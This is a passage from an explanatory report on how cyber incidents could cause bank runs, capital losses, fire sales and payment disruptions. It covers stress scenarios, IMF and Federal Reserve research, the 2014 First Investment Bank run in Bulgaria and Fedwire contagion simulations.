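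To see what a cyber run might do, they took 12 US institutions with at least $250 billion in assets each and used figures from the third quarter of 2018. Together these institutions held more than $2.8 trillion of wholesale deposits, nearly $1.8 trillion of it operational. Duffie and Younger treated all of it as at risk and compared three scenarios:

| Scenario | First day | Following days | Total over 30 days |
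| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on the LCR rule | 10% | Slows to a constant rate over two weeks | 24% |
| Adverse cyber run | 20% | 10% a day for the next week | 50% |
| Severe cyber run | 30% | 20% on day 2, then 10% a day until day 10 | 75% |

The daily rates must apply to the money still in the bank, because the severe scenario's rates would otherwise add up to more than 100 percent. On that reading, a bank in that scenario loses half of its wholesale deposits in three days and about three quarters in ten.

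The severe scenario looked extreme in 2019 but looks less so now. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, studied the three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023. It found that two of them, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, lost half of their deposits in three business days, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. No cyber incident was involved, and both banks depended unusually heavily on large uninsured depositors, but deposits can clearly leave as fast as the severe scenario assumes.

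The 12 institutions held liquid assets equal to 78 percent of their wholesale deposits. About a third of these assets were reserves, which are money held at the central bank that a bank can pay out the same day. Most of the rest were US government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, which Duffie and Younger assumed would take at least a day to turn into cash. They found that an average bank of the largest type could meet all withdrawals in the adverse scenario but would run moderately short in the severe one, because first-day withdrawals equal 30 percent of wholesale deposits and reserves equal only about 25 percent.

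Despite this shortfall, Duffie and Younger concluded that the banks had enough liquidity to survive "even a relatively extreme cyber run." Their calculation assumes that a bank can sell its securities but not borrow against them. In practice, it could borrow against them the same day, in the market or from the Federal Reserve.

Custody banks, which hold securities on behalf of other institutions, were weaker than average. Their liquid assets were worth only about 50 percent of their wholesale deposits, and their reserves 17 percent. Such a bank would use up all its liquid assets in the adverse scenario. In the severe scenario, it could pay only two thirds of the withdrawals without borrowing.

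The result also depends on lenders remaining willing to lend. A loan against US government bonds is normally among the safest, but a lender who fears that an attack will trap its cash may refuse whatever the collateral. Duffie and Younger call this plausible in an extreme event, though they do not expect it even in a severe run. A refusal would matter a good deal because such loans would cover the shortfall in the severe scenario. They also call their outflow assumptions "highly conjectural" and assume that selling securities does not lower their price. Younger worked at JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample, but the paper sets out its assumptions in enough detail for anyone to change them.

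The study does not cover small and medium-sized banks.

### What deposits did after real attacks

Barbosa and colleagues argued that there had been no significant cyber runs because past incidents had little effect on financial transactions. If they are right, depositors have kept their money in banks more because outages were short than because depositors are patient.

Milder reactions are easier to measure. The IMF looked at wholesale and retail deposits at US banks from the first quarter of 2014 to the last quarter of 2022, using a method called local projections. It runs a separate regression for each time horizon *h*, from the quarter of the attack to eight quarters later. In simplified form, the equation in the IMF's annex is:

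ln D(t+h) − ln D(t−1) = bank effect + period effect + γ(h) × attack(t) + controls + error

D is a bank's deposits, so the left side is roughly their percentage change since the quarter before the attack. The bank effect accounts for lasting differences between banks, such as one bank always growing faster than its rivals. The period effect accounts for whatever happened to all banks at once, such as the surge in deposits during the pandemic. The controls are the bank's recent deposit flows and recent attacks. γ(h) is the estimated effect of an attack after *h* quarters, once these other factors are accounted for.

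Barbosa and colleagues found modest and somewhat persistent outflows across all banks. The effect was larger at smaller banks, which they defined as the bottom two thirds by deposits. Both retail and wholesale deposits at these banks were about 5 percent lower about six quarters after an attack. When the IMF looked separately at attacks that affected more than 500 accounts, the decline across all banks was modestly stronger, as one would expect if attacks drive customers away.

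A 5 percent decline over a year and a half is much slower than a run. The hypothetical bank from earlier, with deposits of 90 and liquid assets of 15, would lose 4.5, or about 0.75 a quarter. It could easily pay that from liquid assets or from loans as borrowers repaid them, whereas it could not pay when customers asked for 20 in a week. The 5 percent is also relative to what deposits would have been without the attack. If deposits would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, a 5 percent shortfall means they still grew by 4.5 percent.

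A slow decline in deposits can still be expensive. *Assessing Bank Resilience to a Funding Shock* (Achugamonu, Schmidt-Eisenlohr and Seay, 2026) describes how some US banks that lost deposits after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse had to replace them with more expensive wholesale funding. If our small bank replaces its lost 4.5 with borrowing that costs four percentage points more, it pays an extra 0.18 a year. That is 18 percent of its annual profit if it normally earns 1 percent on its assets. This counts as funding strain even without a visible run on the bank.

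The IMF's data record deposits only once a quarter, so they might not show it if customers withdrew a tenth of their money in a week and brought it back a month later. Attacks were also rare, occurring in about 1 percent of bank-quarters (one bank observed for one quarter). A bank whose management is getting worse may also both neglect its security and lose customers. The bank effect cannot correct for this because it captures only lasting differences between banks, although the controls for recent deposit flows should help a little.

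Other research finds that breaches reduce deposits, but with different timing. Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches* summarises a study by Isarin Durongkadej and Emily Wang of US banks that disclosed breaches. Insured deposits often dipped in the same quarter as the announcement. Brokered deposits, large sums that banks gather through intermediaries, tended to fall about a year later. The insured customers' earlier reaction is slightly surprising, since the government guarantees their money. Perhaps they were worried about their personal data, which deposit insurance does not protect.

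A bank's condition before an attack probably affects the outcome. In *Cybersecurity and Bank Distance-to-Default*, Heo (2025) found that banks with higher cybersecurity risk are more likely to default. The association is stronger at banks that are already losing deposits and weaker at those with ample liquidity. Heo describes the evidence as suggestive, and measures a bank's exposure to cyber risk rather than its response to a particular attack.

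### How much a bank can lose before its ratio falls to 100 percent

The IMF had no large cyber run to study, so it asked how big an outflow a bank could take before it broke the LCR rule. It measured this with the reverse outflow rate, the share of a class of deposits that must leave for the bank's LCR to fall to 100 percent.

Let H be the bank's liquid assets and N its assumed net outflow, so that the LCR is H divided by N. Let D be the amount of one kind of deposit and r the run-off rate for it. If a share R of these deposits leaves, two things happen:

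- Liquid assets fall by R × D, because the bank sells them to pay its customers.
- The assumed net outflow falls by R × r × D, because deposits that have already left cannot leave again.

The LCR reaches 100 percent when the two amounts are equal:

H − R × D = N − R × r × D

Solving for R gives:

R = (H − N) / [D × (1 − r)]

The numerator is the bank's surplus over the requirement, and the denominator is the surplus it would lose if all of these deposits left. For example, a bank with liquid assets of 150 and an assumed net outflow of 120 has an LCR of 125 percent and a surplus of 30.

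| | Wholesale deposits | Retail deposits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount (D) | 200 | 400 |
| Run-off rate (r) | 40% | 5% |
| D × (1 − r) | 120 | 380 |
| Reverse outflow rate | 30 / 120 = 25% | 30 / 380 = about 8% |

If 25 percent of wholesale deposits leave, the bank pays out 50 and has 100 of liquid assets left. Its assumed net outflow falls by 20 (40 percent of 50), also to 100.

Barbosa and colleagues applied this formula to large banks around the world and found that about 20 percent of them would fall below the requirement if 25 percent of wholesale deposits left, and about 60 percent would if 25 percent of retail deposits left. The chapter's text mentions 80 banks and a note to its chart mentions 88, possibly because, according to the annex, 80 of the 88 banks supplied figures for September 2023 and the rest had older ones.

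The formula shows that retail deposits aren't more dangerous than wholesale deposits, even though their reverse outflow rate is lower in the example. The rate is lower partly because the bank has twice as many retail deposits, so each percentage point that leaves takes twice as much money with it. The run-off rate accounts for the rest of the difference. Regulators assume that few retail customers will leave, so they require few liquid assets against retail deposits, and the bank's ratio gets little relief when those deposits do leave. Likewise, a high reverse outflow rate doesn't make wholesale deposits safe, because it partly reflects regulators' expectation that many of them will leave.

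A 25 percent outflow is no higher than the US rule already assumes for wholesale deposits, but it is about eight times the rate the rule assumes for stable retail deposits.

The chapter also reports that banks with low reverse outflow rates tend to have worse cybersecurity. The IMF divided the banks into four groups by reverse outflow rate and compared their ratings from Bitsight, a company that scores organisations' cybersecurity from 250 to 900 on such things as malware on their networks and how carefully they maintain their systems. The median rating was lower among the banks that could withstand the smallest deposit outflows.

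There is only weak evidence that the same banks are both easy to attack and quick to run short of funding, which would be worrying. The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the banks, and the IMF's analysis finds that Bitsight ratings generally fall as firms get larger, probably because bigger firms attract more attacks. The largest banks do better than others on measures of data security management. A low rating may therefore reflect how often criminals try to break in as much as how likely they are to succeed.

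### What falling below 100 percent would mean

A bank with an LCR below 100 percent has broken a rule, but it can still pay its customers. If the example bank lost 25 percent of its retail deposits, it would pay out 100, leaving it with 50 in liquid assets and an LCR of about 43 percent. Ignoring other withdrawals, it would run out of liquid assets only after losing 37.5 percent of its retail deposits or 75 percent of its wholesale ones, compared with reverse outflow rates of 8 and 25 percent. The IMF's figures therefore count banks that would have to answer to their supervisors, many of which would be far from closing.

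Retail outflows of 25 percent are also unlikely in most circumstances. The FDIC's study of the 2023 failures found that customers with fully insured deposits of $250,000 or less "generally did not run", according to Banking Dive. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026) likewise reports that depositors with substantial uninsured funds were far more likely to leave than insured retail customers. The largest depositors left fastest. Banking Dive reports that they withdrew all or nearly all of their money, and puts the threshold for this group at $6 million at First Republic Bank, $16 million at Signature and $49 million at Silicon Valley Bank. The IMF's result for wholesale deposits, though less alarming, therefore deserves more attention than its result for retail deposits.

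It is less certain how far the FDIC's finding applies to a cyber run. Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails, but it doesn't keep their cards working during an outage. Insured customers had nothing to gain by leaving in 2023, but a cyber incident that cut them off from their accounts for a week might well make them want a second bank.

A good LCR can also be misleading during an outage, because the ratio counts liquid assets at full value whether or not the bank can access them. Suppose an attack disables the system the example bank uses to sell and pledge its bonds, but customers can still withdraw money. If only 50 of its 150 in liquid assets is accessible cash, the bank will run out of cash after losing 25 percent of its wholesale deposits or 12.5 percent of its retail deposits. Its LCR before the withdrawals would still be 125 percent. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge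 that regulators did not design liquidity requirements mainly around cyber incidents.

Even when all its systems are working, a bank can comply with the rule and still be unable to withstand a large wholesale run. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2023), Duffie described a hypothetical bank with liquid assets of 300 and operational wholesale deposits of 900. The rule assumes that 25 percent of these deposits, or 225, will leave, so the bank appears to have enough liquid assets. If wholesale customers withdrew all their deposits, those assets would cover only a third of the withdrawals.

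The LCR tests therefore overestimate retail outflows in an ordinary crisis, but they may underestimate outflows from a bank whose systems are down. They also cover 30 days, although whether the bank can meet its outflows might depend on the first two or three.

### The run on First Investment Bank

The closest thing to a real cyber run happened in Bulgaria in June 2014. Barbosa and colleagues cite it when discussing how much money might leave a bank after a severe incident, and Duffie and Younger also mention it. The fullest account is in the European Commission's *State aid SA.39854 (2014/N)* (2014), a decision on government support for First Investment Bank, the country's third-largest bank.

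The crisis began at Corporate Commercial Bank, Bulgaria's fourth-largest bank. On 20 June, it told the central bank that it had run out of liquid assets, and it stopped making payments. The central bank took control of it two days later. First Investment Bank was then the only other large bank with Bulgarian owners, and people began to doubt it too.

Someone sent text messages and e-mails advising people to withdraw their money. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian bank under assault in smear campaign issues assurances* (2014) reports that the messages went to the media and other opinion leaders and alleged that two banks were unstable. On Friday 27 June, customers withdrew 788 million leva from First Investment Bank, more than 10 percent of its deposits. The bank stopped serving customers at 3 p.m. and said it would resume normal operations on Monday.

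That Sunday, the government deposited 1.2 billion leva in the bank. Depositors withdrew 1.424 billion leva between 20 June and 3 July, about 19 percent of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2013.

First Investment Bank was profitable, and at the end of 2013 its liquid funds had equalled 26.4 percent of its deposits, well above the central bank's minimum of 20 percent. That implies liquid funds of about 2 billion leva, and two weeks of withdrawals would have used up around 70 percent of them. The European Commission concluded that the bank could not have survived the shock with a less liquid balance sheet.

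Whether this was a cyber run depends on the definition. According to Bruegel's *A spam newsletter caused a bank run in Bulgaria*, the government and the central bank both blamed a "cyber attack", and the authorities arrested six people. But the accounts describe false messages about the bank and no break-in to its systems. Nobody corrupted its records or locked its customers out, so it was a rumour that spread electronically rather than a cyber incident.

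The failure of Corporate Commercial Bank makes the effect of the messages even harder to judge. Customers had just watched a bank of similar size stop paying, and some would surely have withdrawn money without the messages. The Sofia Globe also mentions that rumours had caused a brief run on First Investment Bank in May 2008, so the bank may have been unusually vulnerable to rumours.

The case is more useful as evidence about retail depositors. About 74 percent of First Investment Bank's deposits came from retail customers, who normally leave their money in place, yet more than a tenth of all deposits left in a day. That is more than the 8 percent retail outflow that would reduce the example bank's LCR to 100 percent. These customers also had reason to worry about access because Corporate Commercial Bank's depositors had been unable to use their accounts for a week. The outflow over two weeks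 was still below the 25 percent in the IMF's test, despite a failed rival and a hostile campaign, but the government's deposit may have helped to stop it.

Later research gives only limited support to the idea that technology makes such runs much worse. In *Mind the App*, Fascione, Scheubel and colleagues (2025) found that greater use of online banking slightly amplified extreme deposit outflows at large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly. The availability of a mobile app added nothing further, and social media mattered only in isolated cases, of which First Investment Bank could be one. A British study gives more cause for concern about the future. Howcroft, in *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows*, reports its warning that fake news stories written by AI could persuade customers that their money is not safe.

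*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* finds that, historically, runs on banks with sound fundamentals had little effect on their long-term viability, while weak banks that survived a run lost more of their deposits. This is somewhat reassuring about cyber runs, since an attack can hit a healthy bank. Recovery can still be slow. First Investment Bank did not expect to regain its earlier level of deposits until 2016, and in November 2014 the Bulgarian authorities asked to leave 900 million leva of state money there for another 18 months. Repaying all of it on time would have pushed the bank's liquidity below the central bank's minimum.

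## How losses and withdrawals can threaten solvency

A cyber incident can make a bank insolvent by costing it more than its capital, or by setting off withdrawals that force it to sell assets for less than they are worth. It can also damage the bank's records so badly that nobody can tell whether the bank is solvent.

### Doubts about solvency

The IMF warns of "solvency concerns," which are far less severe than insolvency. The warning would come true if a few lenders charged a bank more because they were unsure of its solvency. Moody's had a similar concern when it lowered its outlook on Equifax, which stayed in business.

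Doubts can still damage a bank because depositors gain little by waiting. A company that receives 4 percent annual interest on a deposit earns about 0.011 percent by leaving the money there one more day. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a tenth of the deposit costs 0.01 percent on average, which cancels nearly all of that interest. The company can therefore have good reason to withdraw its money even if it thinks the bank is almost certainly sound.

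### A loss that uses up capital

Regulators measure a bank's capital mainly by its common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is roughly the shareholders' money minus items such as goodwill that would be worth little in a crisis. They compare CET1 with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond.

JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, had $302.6 billion of CET1 capital at the end of June 2026, according to its *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026). The IMF's one-in-ten-years loss for financial firms, about $2.2 billion, would equal 0.7 percent of that capital and lower the bank's CET1 ratio from 14.2 to 14.1 percent. The loss would probably not reduce capital, though, because profits absorb losses first. dpa-AFX's *JPMorgan Q3 Net Profit Up 6%* (2026) reports that the bank earned $15.31 billion in the third quarter, which is $2.2 billion every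 13 days.

The bank also holds more capital than regulators require. Its tightest requirement is for total capital, a wider measure that includes preferred shares and some long-term debt. Its ratio was 16.3 percent against a required 15.0 percent, a margin of about $28 billion. It could absorb twelve losses of $2.2 billion in quick succession, with no profits to offset them, and still comply. A thirteenth would bring limits on dividends and bonuses, but not closure. JPMorganChase (2026) also reported $590 billion of total loss-absorbing capacity, which adds long-term debt that regulators can use to cover losses if the group fails.

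The same loss would be far more serious at a regional bank. Zions Bancorporation (2026) reported third-quarter earnings of $262 million for its common shareholders. At that rate, it would need just over two years to earn $2.2 billion.

A hypothetical regional bank with $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 11 percent has $6.6 billion of CET1 capital. The loss removes a third of this capital and lowers the ratio to 7.3 percent, just above the 7.0 percent requirement, including the safety buffer, for JPMorganChase's main banking subsidiary. The bank is still solvent and within the rules, but few depositors would be reassured by a margin of 0.3 percentage points after learning that it had lost a third of its capital.

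A regional bank is unlikely to suffer such a loss, however, because the IMF's figure describes the worst case among all financial firms in a country. The Cyentia Institute's data give a better idea of what a bank like Zions might face. Among companies with annual revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, one incident in twenty cost more than $61.8 million, which Zions earns in about three weeks.

The IMF puts a $2.5 billion loss at about 800 percent of the average firm's operating income, a measure that concerns firms in general and not bank capital. The loss is less than 1 percent of JPMorganChase's CET1. Applying the 800 percent figure to the bank's own profit would instead imply a loss of about $490 billion, or eight years of profit at the latest quarter's rate, which would wipe out all of its CET1.

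### Operational-risk capital and insurance

The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, require banks to hold capital for operational risk. This is the risk of loss from mistakes, fraud, failed systems and outside events, so it includes cyber incidents. Regulators add an amount for this risk to the bank's risk-weighted assets, as if the bank had made more loans, and the bank must hold capital against the larger total.

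At JPMorganChase, operational risk accounts for $460 billion of $2.12 trillion in risk-weighted assets, more than a fifth. The basic 8 percent minimum for total capital requires the bank to hold $37 billion against that risk, about 17 times the IMF's extreme loss. But the same capital also has to cover losses from lawsuits, rogue traders and bad loans.

Smaller US banks don't have to hold capital against operational risk. The largest ones must calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, using an "advanced" method that includes operational risk and a "standardized" one that leaves it out. A regional bank such as Zions uses only the standardized method. As a result, only the banks that could most easily absorb a cyber loss must hold operational-risk capital, even though such a loss could badly hurt smaller ones. Regional banks often hold more capital than required, which helps, but nobody has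 sized that surplus for cyber risk.

A US proposal of March 2026 would only partly change this. It would give the largest banks a single calculation with a new operational-risk component and let most other banks choose whether to adopt it. JPMorganChase estimates the proposal would raise its required CET1 by about 6 percent, or 4 percent after a related change to the surcharge for the most important global banks.

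Insurance adds little protection against an extreme loss. According to Barbosa and colleagues, about 60 percent of US cyber policies have limits below $1 million, and almost all have limits below $10 million. A $10 million policy would cover less than half a percent of a $2.2 billion loss. Large companies can combine several policies, so their total cover may be higher, but covering the full loss would take 220 policies of that size. Insurers also pay only after assessing a claim, which is too late for a bank that needs cash within days.

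### Selling assets at a loss

A bank can lose its capital through withdrawals even if the incident itself costs nothing. Suppose a bank holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans and owes depositors 92, which leaves capital of 8.

Customers lose confidence after an attack and withdraw 20. The bank pays 10 from its cash and has to raise the other 10 by selling loans. If buyers pay 20 percent less than the loans are worth, the bank must sell loans worth 12.5 to get 10, and the loss of 2.5 reduces its capital to 5.5.

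In general, let W be the withdrawals, C the cash, K the capital and d the discount that buyers demand. The bank's loss is:

loss = (W − C) × d / (1 − d)

The bank becomes insolvent when this loss exceeds K, which happens once the discount is larger than:

d* = K / (K + W − C)

With withdrawals of 20, this is 8/18, or about 44 percent. Buyers would rarely demand that much for sound loans. But the figure falls quickly as withdrawals grow:

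| Withdrawals | Share of deposits | Cash to raise from sales | Discount that makes the bank insolvent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 22% | 10 | 44% |
| 30 | 33% | 20 | 29% |
| 46 | 50% | 36 | 18% |
| 60 | 65% | 50 | 14% |

If half of the deposits left, a discount of 20 percent would be enough to ruin the bank.

A direct cash loss makes this worse, because it reduces cash and capital together. If thieves steal 4 before the run begins, the bank has 6 in cash and 4 in capital. It must then raise 14 to pay out 20, and a discount of 22 percent, half the earlier figure, makes it insolvent. A loss that a bank could easily survive without a run can therefore leave it much more exposed to one.

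The sale may also raise new doubts about the bank. After selling at a 20 percent discount, the bank still has loans worth 77.5 and owes depositors 72. If outsiders assume that the remaining loans would sell at the same discount, they will value them at 62 and conclude that the bank is insolvent by 10. They would be wrong if the bank could keep the loans until borrowers repaid them, but that depends on whether the same outsiders leave their money in the bank.

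This sequence is less likely than the arithmetic might suggest. Many banks hold government bonds, which they can usually sell for close to their full value, so they would sell loans last. They can also borrow against their loans instead of selling them at a loss. The deposit declines that the IMF measured after real attacks were gradual enough for a bank to meet from loan repayments. Barbosa and colleagues concluded that liquidity requirements had generally been sufficient for such outflows.

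A fire sale can threaten solvency only if the cyber incident causes a large, fast run at a bank that cannot borrow. A cyberattack makes being unable to borrow more plausible than in an ordinary crisis, because it may disable the systems the bank uses to pledge its assets.

### Records that nobody can trust

Damaged records can raise doubts about solvency even when no money is missing. Suppose attackers scramble the example bank's loan ledger before any withdrawals. Until the bank restores a clean copy, it can prove only 80 of its 90 in loans. With its cash of 10, its provable assets total 90, which is 2 less than it owes. Its borrowers still owe the full 90, so its true capital is 8, but the bank cannot prove it.

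The usual ways of calming such doubts all depend on good records. A sound bank can normally publish its accounts or find a buyer, but no auditor would approve accounts based on unreliable records, and no rival would bid without examining the loans. A central bank has to know which loans exist before it can lend against them. If supervisors close the bank, the deposit insurer needs to know how much each customer had in it.

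Corrupted deposit records can also cause a real loss, because customers will report only the errors that hurt them. If an attacker adds 5 to some accounts and takes 5 from others, the total is still 92, so checking the total alone would not reveal the error. Customers who are missing money complain, and the bank restores the 5. Those who gained may keep quiet or spend the money. If the bank never identifies them, its deposits rise to 97 and its capital falls from 8 to 3.

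Backups can restore altered records only if they were made before the tampering began. If an attacker changes records slowly for a month, a month of backups may contain the same errors. The bank then has to find the last clean copy and reconstruct every transaction since. It may need to stay closed in the meantime, because each new payment would be based on a balance that could be wrong.

The closest case in the 2024 chapter is an attack on Banco de Chile in May 2018. It affected 9,000 computers and 500 servers and obscured the theft of $10 million through a fraudulent transfer on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. To secure its accounts, the bank disconnected workstations and suspended operations at 400 branches for two weeks.

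The attack on Banco de Chile hid a $10 million theft, which is less serious than falsifying customers' balances and was too small to threaten a bank with 400 branches. The case does support the idea that a bank may have to shut down much of its business while it works out what an attacker has done. Barbosa and colleagues describe no bank whose solvency came into question because of damaged records, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning alone.

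### Whether large banks could absorb the loss

Financial firms in the IMF's data reported almost $12 billion in direct losses from cyber incidents over two decades. JPMorganChase earned more than that in the third quarter of 2026, so no cyber loss recorded so far seems large enough to make a very large bank insolvent.

None of the banks whose incidents appear in the 2024 chapter failed. First Investment Bank in Bulgaria did need government support, but this followed false rumours and the collapse of a rival rather than a break-in. The clearest failure was outside banking, at the cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, which lost 850,000 bitcoins to hackers, according to Barbosa and colleagues, and went bankrupt in 2014. The direct loss left it insolvent because it owed customers assets that it no longer had. But Mt. Gox did not have to meet a bank's capital requirements, so its collapse is weak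 evidence of what would happen to a bank.

Past losses depend partly on luck and on controls that happened to work. In February 2016, hackers stole credentials from Bangladesh's central bank and sent fraudulent transfer requests to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it had an account. The New York bank blocked $850 million of the transfers. About $101 million got through, and the thieves moved $81 million of it through casinos. The recorded loss is less than a tenth of what they tried to take. Even the full amount would be only about six days of profit for JPMorganChase.

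Much larger losses are possible in theory. The IMF's curve for all firms implies a one-in-a-hundred-years loss of about $57 billion, which would push JPMorganChase below its total capital requirement but leave it with some $245 billion of CET1. Only the heaviest-tailed version of the IMF's model implies a loss, close to $350 billion, that exceeds the bank's entire CET1. The objection therefore holds for losses near the IMF's published estimate. For larger losses, it depends on a part of the curve for which there are almost no data.

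Small banks are more vulnerable to direct losses. The hypothetical bank from the start of the report had $100 million in assets and $10 million in capital. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the median loss at companies with less than $100 million in revenue was $357,000, which would take less than 4 percent of that capital. But one incident in twenty cost more than $9.1 million, which would take over 90 percent of it. The comparison is imperfect because many companies in that group are bigger than such a bank and small losses often go unreported. Still, a direct loss could cause a small bank to fail. Its failure would hurt its owners and some of its customers, but on its own it would hardly threaten the financial system.

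Indirect losses matter for banks of every size, but nobody knows how much. Barbosa and colleagues cite estimates of the total cost of cyber incidents that range from 1 to 10 percent of global GDP, which is too wide a range to be much use for setting capital. For a bank, the main indirect costs are probably lost customers and more expensive funding. These reduce profits over several years instead of reducing capital immediately, so a profitable bank has time to adjust, but a bank that was barely profitable before the attack may not.

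The most serious reply to the objection is that other banks may be in trouble at the same time. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI makes it more likely that attackers will hit the same weakness at several institutions within a short time. JPMorganChase's capital would still cover its own direct loss, but its assets would sell for less because the natural buyers of a bank's loans are other banks, which would also be short of cash. The discount in the fire-sale example could then rise well above 20 percent even if the quality of the loans had not changed.

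An attack could also come during a recession. Barbosa and colleagues cite research suggesting that cyber risk may increase when financial conditions are bad. If the bank in the example had already lost 3 on bad loans, its capital would be 5, and withdrawals of 20 would make it insolvent at a discount of 33 percent instead of 44 percent.

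## How stopped payments spread trouble to other banks and markets

A bank that stops sending payments can cause trouble at other banks even if it hasn't failed or lost any money, because most banks rely on the payments they receive during the day to cover the ones they send.

### How money piles up at one bank

US banks make most of their large payments to each other through Fedwire, a system that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) runs. Each bank keeps its reserves in an account at the Fed. When one bank pays another, the Fed immediately moves reserves between their accounts, and the payment is final.

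Suppose three banks each start the day with reserves of 20. Bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100. None of them has 100, but they can still pay each other in full. A sends 20 to B, B adds its own 20 and sends 40 to C, C adds its own 20 and sends 60 to A, and the money goes round again until all three have paid. Each ends the day with 20.

Suppose an attack disables the software A uses to send payments. A can still receive money, because the Fed credits its account whether or not A's computers work. B sends its 20 to C, and C adds its own 20 and sends 40 to A. The money stays in A's account because A can't send payments.

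| Bank | Reserves at the start | Owes | Has paid | Reserves when payments stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (attacked) | 20 | 100 to B | 0 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 100 to C | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 100 to A | 40 | 0 |

The banks have made only 60 of the 300 in payments due. A owes 100 of the 240 still unpaid, and B and C, whose systems are working normally, owe the other 140.

A loan of 80 from the Fed would let B pay C in full, and C could then pay A in full. Once A's software worked again, A would pay B, B would repay the Fed, and all three banks would be back to 20. But if the attack had damaged A's records so badly that A never paid, B's shortage of cash would become a loss of up to 100.

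### A simulated attack on one of the busiest US banks

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, used real payment data to simulate this kind of attack. They estimated that an attack on one of the five banks most active in Fedwire would impair 31 percent of the network on average. An earlier version with the same title (2020) explains the method and gives an estimate of 38 percent.

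For each business day of 2018, the researchers removed every payment that one of the five banks had sent and left all other payments as they were. They then recalculated how much every other bank would have had in reserves at the end of the day. A bank counted as impaired if its reserves fell below this threshold:

threshold = average reserves over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the bank's reserves normally vary from day to day.

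In the earlier version, only 6 percent of banks became impaired, but they held 38 percent of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The five busiest banks send close to half of all Fedwire payments, many of them to each other, so an attack on one very large bank often harms another.

A bank counts as "impaired" when its reserves are unusually low for that bank, even if it can still make every payment due. For example, a bank whose reserves average $100 billion, with a standard deviation of $5 billion, would count as impaired at $89 billion. The researchers used this threshold because they could not observe how much each bank needed. Their estimate therefore includes some banks that would be far from running out of reserves.

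Banks also hold more reserves relative to their payments than in the three-bank example, where each unit of reserves has to change hands five times. In 2018, Fedwire payments averaged about $2.8 trillion a day and banks held roughly $2 trillion in reserves, so each dollar of reserves changed hands about 1.4 times a day. The Fed greatly increased the supply of reserves after the 2008 financial crisis, and Eisenbach and colleagues note that the ratio of payments to reserves has fallen about a hundredfold since the crisis.

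The basic simulation assumes that other banks keep paying as usual. In a second version, a bank stops sending money once its net outflow for the day exceeds the largest it had in 2018. This hoarding hardly raises the share of the network that becomes impaired, because a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves even though it leaves others short.

Hoarding does far more damage to the payments themselves. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the missing payments could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. The ratios in the earlier version imply that an ordinary day's Fedwire payments are about 30 times daily GDP, so 2.5 times daily GDP would be around 8 percent of the usual total. Most of the missing payments are ones the attacked bank failed to send, while those that other banks withheld came to about 0.75 times daily GDP on average.

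An attacker could do more harm by choosing which day to strike. Compared with an average day, the impact was about 11 percent greater on dates known for heavy payments, about 25 percent greater on the attacked bank's own busiest days, and about 63 percent greater on the worst day of the year. The attacker could find the dates known for heavy payments in published research, but would need inside information to identify the other days.

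Attacks on small banks or a shared technology company can also disrupt the payment network. On 23 of 250 business days, a simultaneous attack on a well-chosen group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired at least one of the five busiest banks. Including US branches of foreign banks, which are often small but make large payments, raised the number to 180 days. An attack on one technology company that served several large and medium-sized banks would have impaired an average of 60 percent of the network by assets.

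Duration matters even more, as the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, about half of banks' total reserves. The researchers also considered what would happen if the missing payments never arrived, for instance because the attacked bank had lost its records. At the 95th percentile of affected banks, the loss would equal 37 percent of tier 1 capital, a measure slightly wider than CET1. This permanent loss is the study's clearest link between stopped payments and solvency.

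All these results assume that the attacked bank sends nothing all day and has no other way to pay.

### A real attack on a supplier to banks

Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied a real cyberattack that lasted several days and knocked a company offline. The company supplies banks with technology, including their connection to Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft kept its name, the dates and the exact length of the attack confidential. According to a slide presentation by Kotidis, the company serves thousands of financial institutions worldwide.

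Most of the detail is in the 2023 working paper of the same title by Kotidis and Schreft. When the company discovered the attack, it disconnected its servers to limit the damage, which left more than 50 banks and other institutions without their usual way of sending Fedwire payments. The average institution affected was in the top tenth of US banks by assets, but none was among the few very large banks that send most of the money.

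These banks could still enter payments on a website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call. Switching was slow, partly because staff needed prior authorisation and a way to prove their identity. On the first day, 74 percent of the banks sent at least one payment, compared with 93 percent normally. The total value of their payments was 72 percent lower than on the same day a week earlier.

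To isolate the attack's effect, Kotidis and Schreft compared the payments that affected and unaffected banks sent to the same recipient on the same day. They estimated that the attack reduced the value of affected banks' payments by 46 percent on the first day, 18 percent on the last and around 20 percent on the days between. These banks normally sent 0.7 percent of all Fedwire payments by value, so Kotidis and Schreft calculated that the attack disrupted 0.32 percent of the total on the first day.

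That may be slightly too low, because the 46 percent is an average that weights every pair of banks equally, regardless of how much they exchange. The total fell by 72 percent, and using that figure gives 0.5 percent of Fedwire payments, which is still very little.

Money built up at the affected banks much as it does in the three-bank example. They kept receiving payments they could not pass on, and their reserves rose by 16 percent relative to those of other banks. About 60 percent of the unaffected banks that received Fedwire payments normally got some of their incoming money from affected banks, and among those that did, the average share was 15 percent. The more a bank depended on payments from affected banks, the more its incoming money fell.

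How these banks made up the difference depended on their size:

- Small banks were more likely to borrow from the Fed's discount window, through which it lends to banks against collateral. This was especially true of those with few reserves and no recent borrowing from other lenders.
- Some larger banks borrowed reserves overnight in the federal funds market, mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders.
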